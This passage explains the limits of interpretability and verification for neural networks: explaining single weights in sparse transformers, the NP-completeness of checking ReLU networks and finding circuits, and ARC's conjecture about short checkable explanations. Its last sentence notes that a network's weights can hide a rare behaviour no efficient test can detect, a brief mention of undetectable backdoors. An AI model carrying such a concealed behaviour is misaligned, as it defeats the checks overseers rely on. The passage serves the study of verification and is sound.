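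Later work has tried to explain single weights instead of tasks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a test of whether researchers can understand a weight across all the training data, using a language model to help write the explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this is possible for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. These explanations aren't limited to one task, but the training data doesn't include every possible input.

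### How hard the problem is in general

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break a given rule is NP-complete. In the worst case, every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this.

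We can see where the difficulty comes from by building logic out of ReLUs. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. We can write "not a" as 1 − a. By combining such units, we can make a network that returns 1 only if its inputs satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". Finding out whether the network ever returns 1 then means finding out whether all the conditions can be true together, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

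The proof about the small network at the start of this section needed two cases, one with h2 on and one with it off. A network with 100 such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of on and off. Verification software can often rule out many combinations at once, but not always.

Finding circuits can be hard too. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of this task are intractable, including versions that ask for the smallest circuit. Some easier versions are tractable, such as finding a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. We can find one by listing all the components in order and using binary search to find a point where adding the next component makes the circuit faithful. This takes only about 20 tests for a million components,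 but the resulting circuit may be almost as large as the network.

These results concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues' method for finding the smallest circuit includes a problem that is also NP-complete, but they note that modern software often solves it efficiently. In some of their experiments, they confirmed that a circuit was as small as possible. Worst-case hardness means that we can't expect one efficient method to work for all networks, but it may still be possible to verify a particular trained network. A researcher who thinks trained networks are easier needs evidence about those networks.

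NP-completeness also leaves open whether short explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, proposed a conjecture about this in 2025. The conjecture is based on the idea that when something extremely unlikely seems to happen in mathematics, there is usually a reason.

The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates and never turn two different strings of bits into the same output. If the strings have 30 bits, about a million of them end in ten zeros. In a circuit with randomly chosen gates, each of these has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. A circuit with no such cases would be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure prevented them.

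The conjecture is that every circuit with no such cases has a fairly short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that the same check rejects every explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. The explanation only has to identify a feature that the circuit has and nearly all random circuits lack, so it need not be a proof. This could help with the structureless errors, because researchers might be able to treat unexplained errors as random until they found a reason to think otherwise, instead of assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way.

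The Alignment Research Center did not prove the conjecture, and applying it to neural networks would require a further step. Even if something similar is true of networks, it would mean only that an explanation exists and is easy to check, not that anyone could find it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's weights can give it a rare behaviour that no efficient test can detect.
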